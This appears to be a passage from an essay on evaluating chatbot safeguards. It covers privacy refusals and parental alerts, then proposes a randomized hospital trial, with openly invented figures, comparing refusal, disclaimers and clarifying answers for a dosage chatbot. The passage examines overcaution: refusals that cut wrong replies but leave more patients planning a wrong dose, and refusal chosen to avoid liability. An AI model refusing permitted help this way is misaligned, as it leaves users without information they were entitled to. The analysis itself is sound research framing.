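If a man asks a chatbot to find his former partner's new address, helping him could endanger her and expose the company to a privacy claim. A team concerned about either harm should therefore want the model to refuse. OpenAI forbids customers from using its services to monitor or profile people in ways that compromise their privacy. Yuan and colleagues' safety training covers private information, which their models must not help anyone locate or disclose.

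Agreement is easy here because the refusal protects someone other than the user, but it is harder when the personal data belongs to a user who needs help. Some of the child safety practitioners wanted chatbots to recommend nearby clinics, which requires knowing roughly where the child is. One practitioner was uneasy about a reply that asked where the child lived, because children may not realise how much they are revealing.

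As a partial solution, another practitioner suggested that the chatbot list what is available at each age instead of asking how old the child is. The child would still get the information, and the company would have less sensitive data to protect.

Alerts to parents are more difficult. OpenAI lets users nominate an adult for it to notify if it detects a risk of self-harm. Such an alert could save a child's life and also help the company show that it had acted. But Cha and colleagues point out that the guardian monitoring a child may be the one harming them.

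### Testing a safeguard by what happens to people

An outcome-based test would compare safeguards by what users do afterwards. The Sichuan hospital trial by Chen and colleagues came close, but it compared having a medical chatbot with not having one. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial of refusals or warnings.

A hospital could run a randomized trial with its dosage chatbot. Each patient who asked about a dose would randomly get one of three safeguards. A researcher would then ask what dose the patient planned to take, and a pharmacist would correct any mistake before the patient took it. The researchers would have to contact everyone, including people who gave up after a refusal, because chat logs don't show what those people did next. The table shows how the results might look for 1,000 patients in each group.

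| Safeguard | Wrong doses in the chatbot's replies | Patients who plan to take a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 80 |
| Answer with a disclaimer | 60 | 70 |
| Ask about kidney function, answer and refer to a pharmacist | 20 | 40 |

With these invented numbers, refusal is the best safeguard if the hospital counts wrong replies and the worst if it counts patients who are about to make a mistake. A hospital worried mainly about lawsuits might still choose refusal, because a patient who guessed wrong after a refusal would find it hard to blame the chatbot.

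To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80 and 40 mistakes per 1,000, a trial like this would need about 550 patients in each of its two groups. In Sichuan, a similar number of visits, roughly 1,060, involved a patient who had used the chatbot beforehand. Rare injuries would be much harder to study. If one safeguard led to two hospital admissions per 1,000 patients and another to one, the trial would need more than 23,000 patients in each group.

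Researchers couldn't use the pharmacist's check in conversations about suicide, and they couldn't ethically give anyone a safeguard they believed was worse. If clinicians had no reason to prefer the old version of a safeguard or the new one, a developer could release the new one to a random half of users a few weeks early. It could then ask volunteers from both halves whether they had contacted a friend, a doctor or a helpline.

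In the survey by Tang and colleagues, participants rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.49 on average and the long-term effects at 4.07. They were mostly judging other people's experiences, but if real users feel the same way, a questionnaire sent an hour after a refusal would get lower ratings than one sent a month later.
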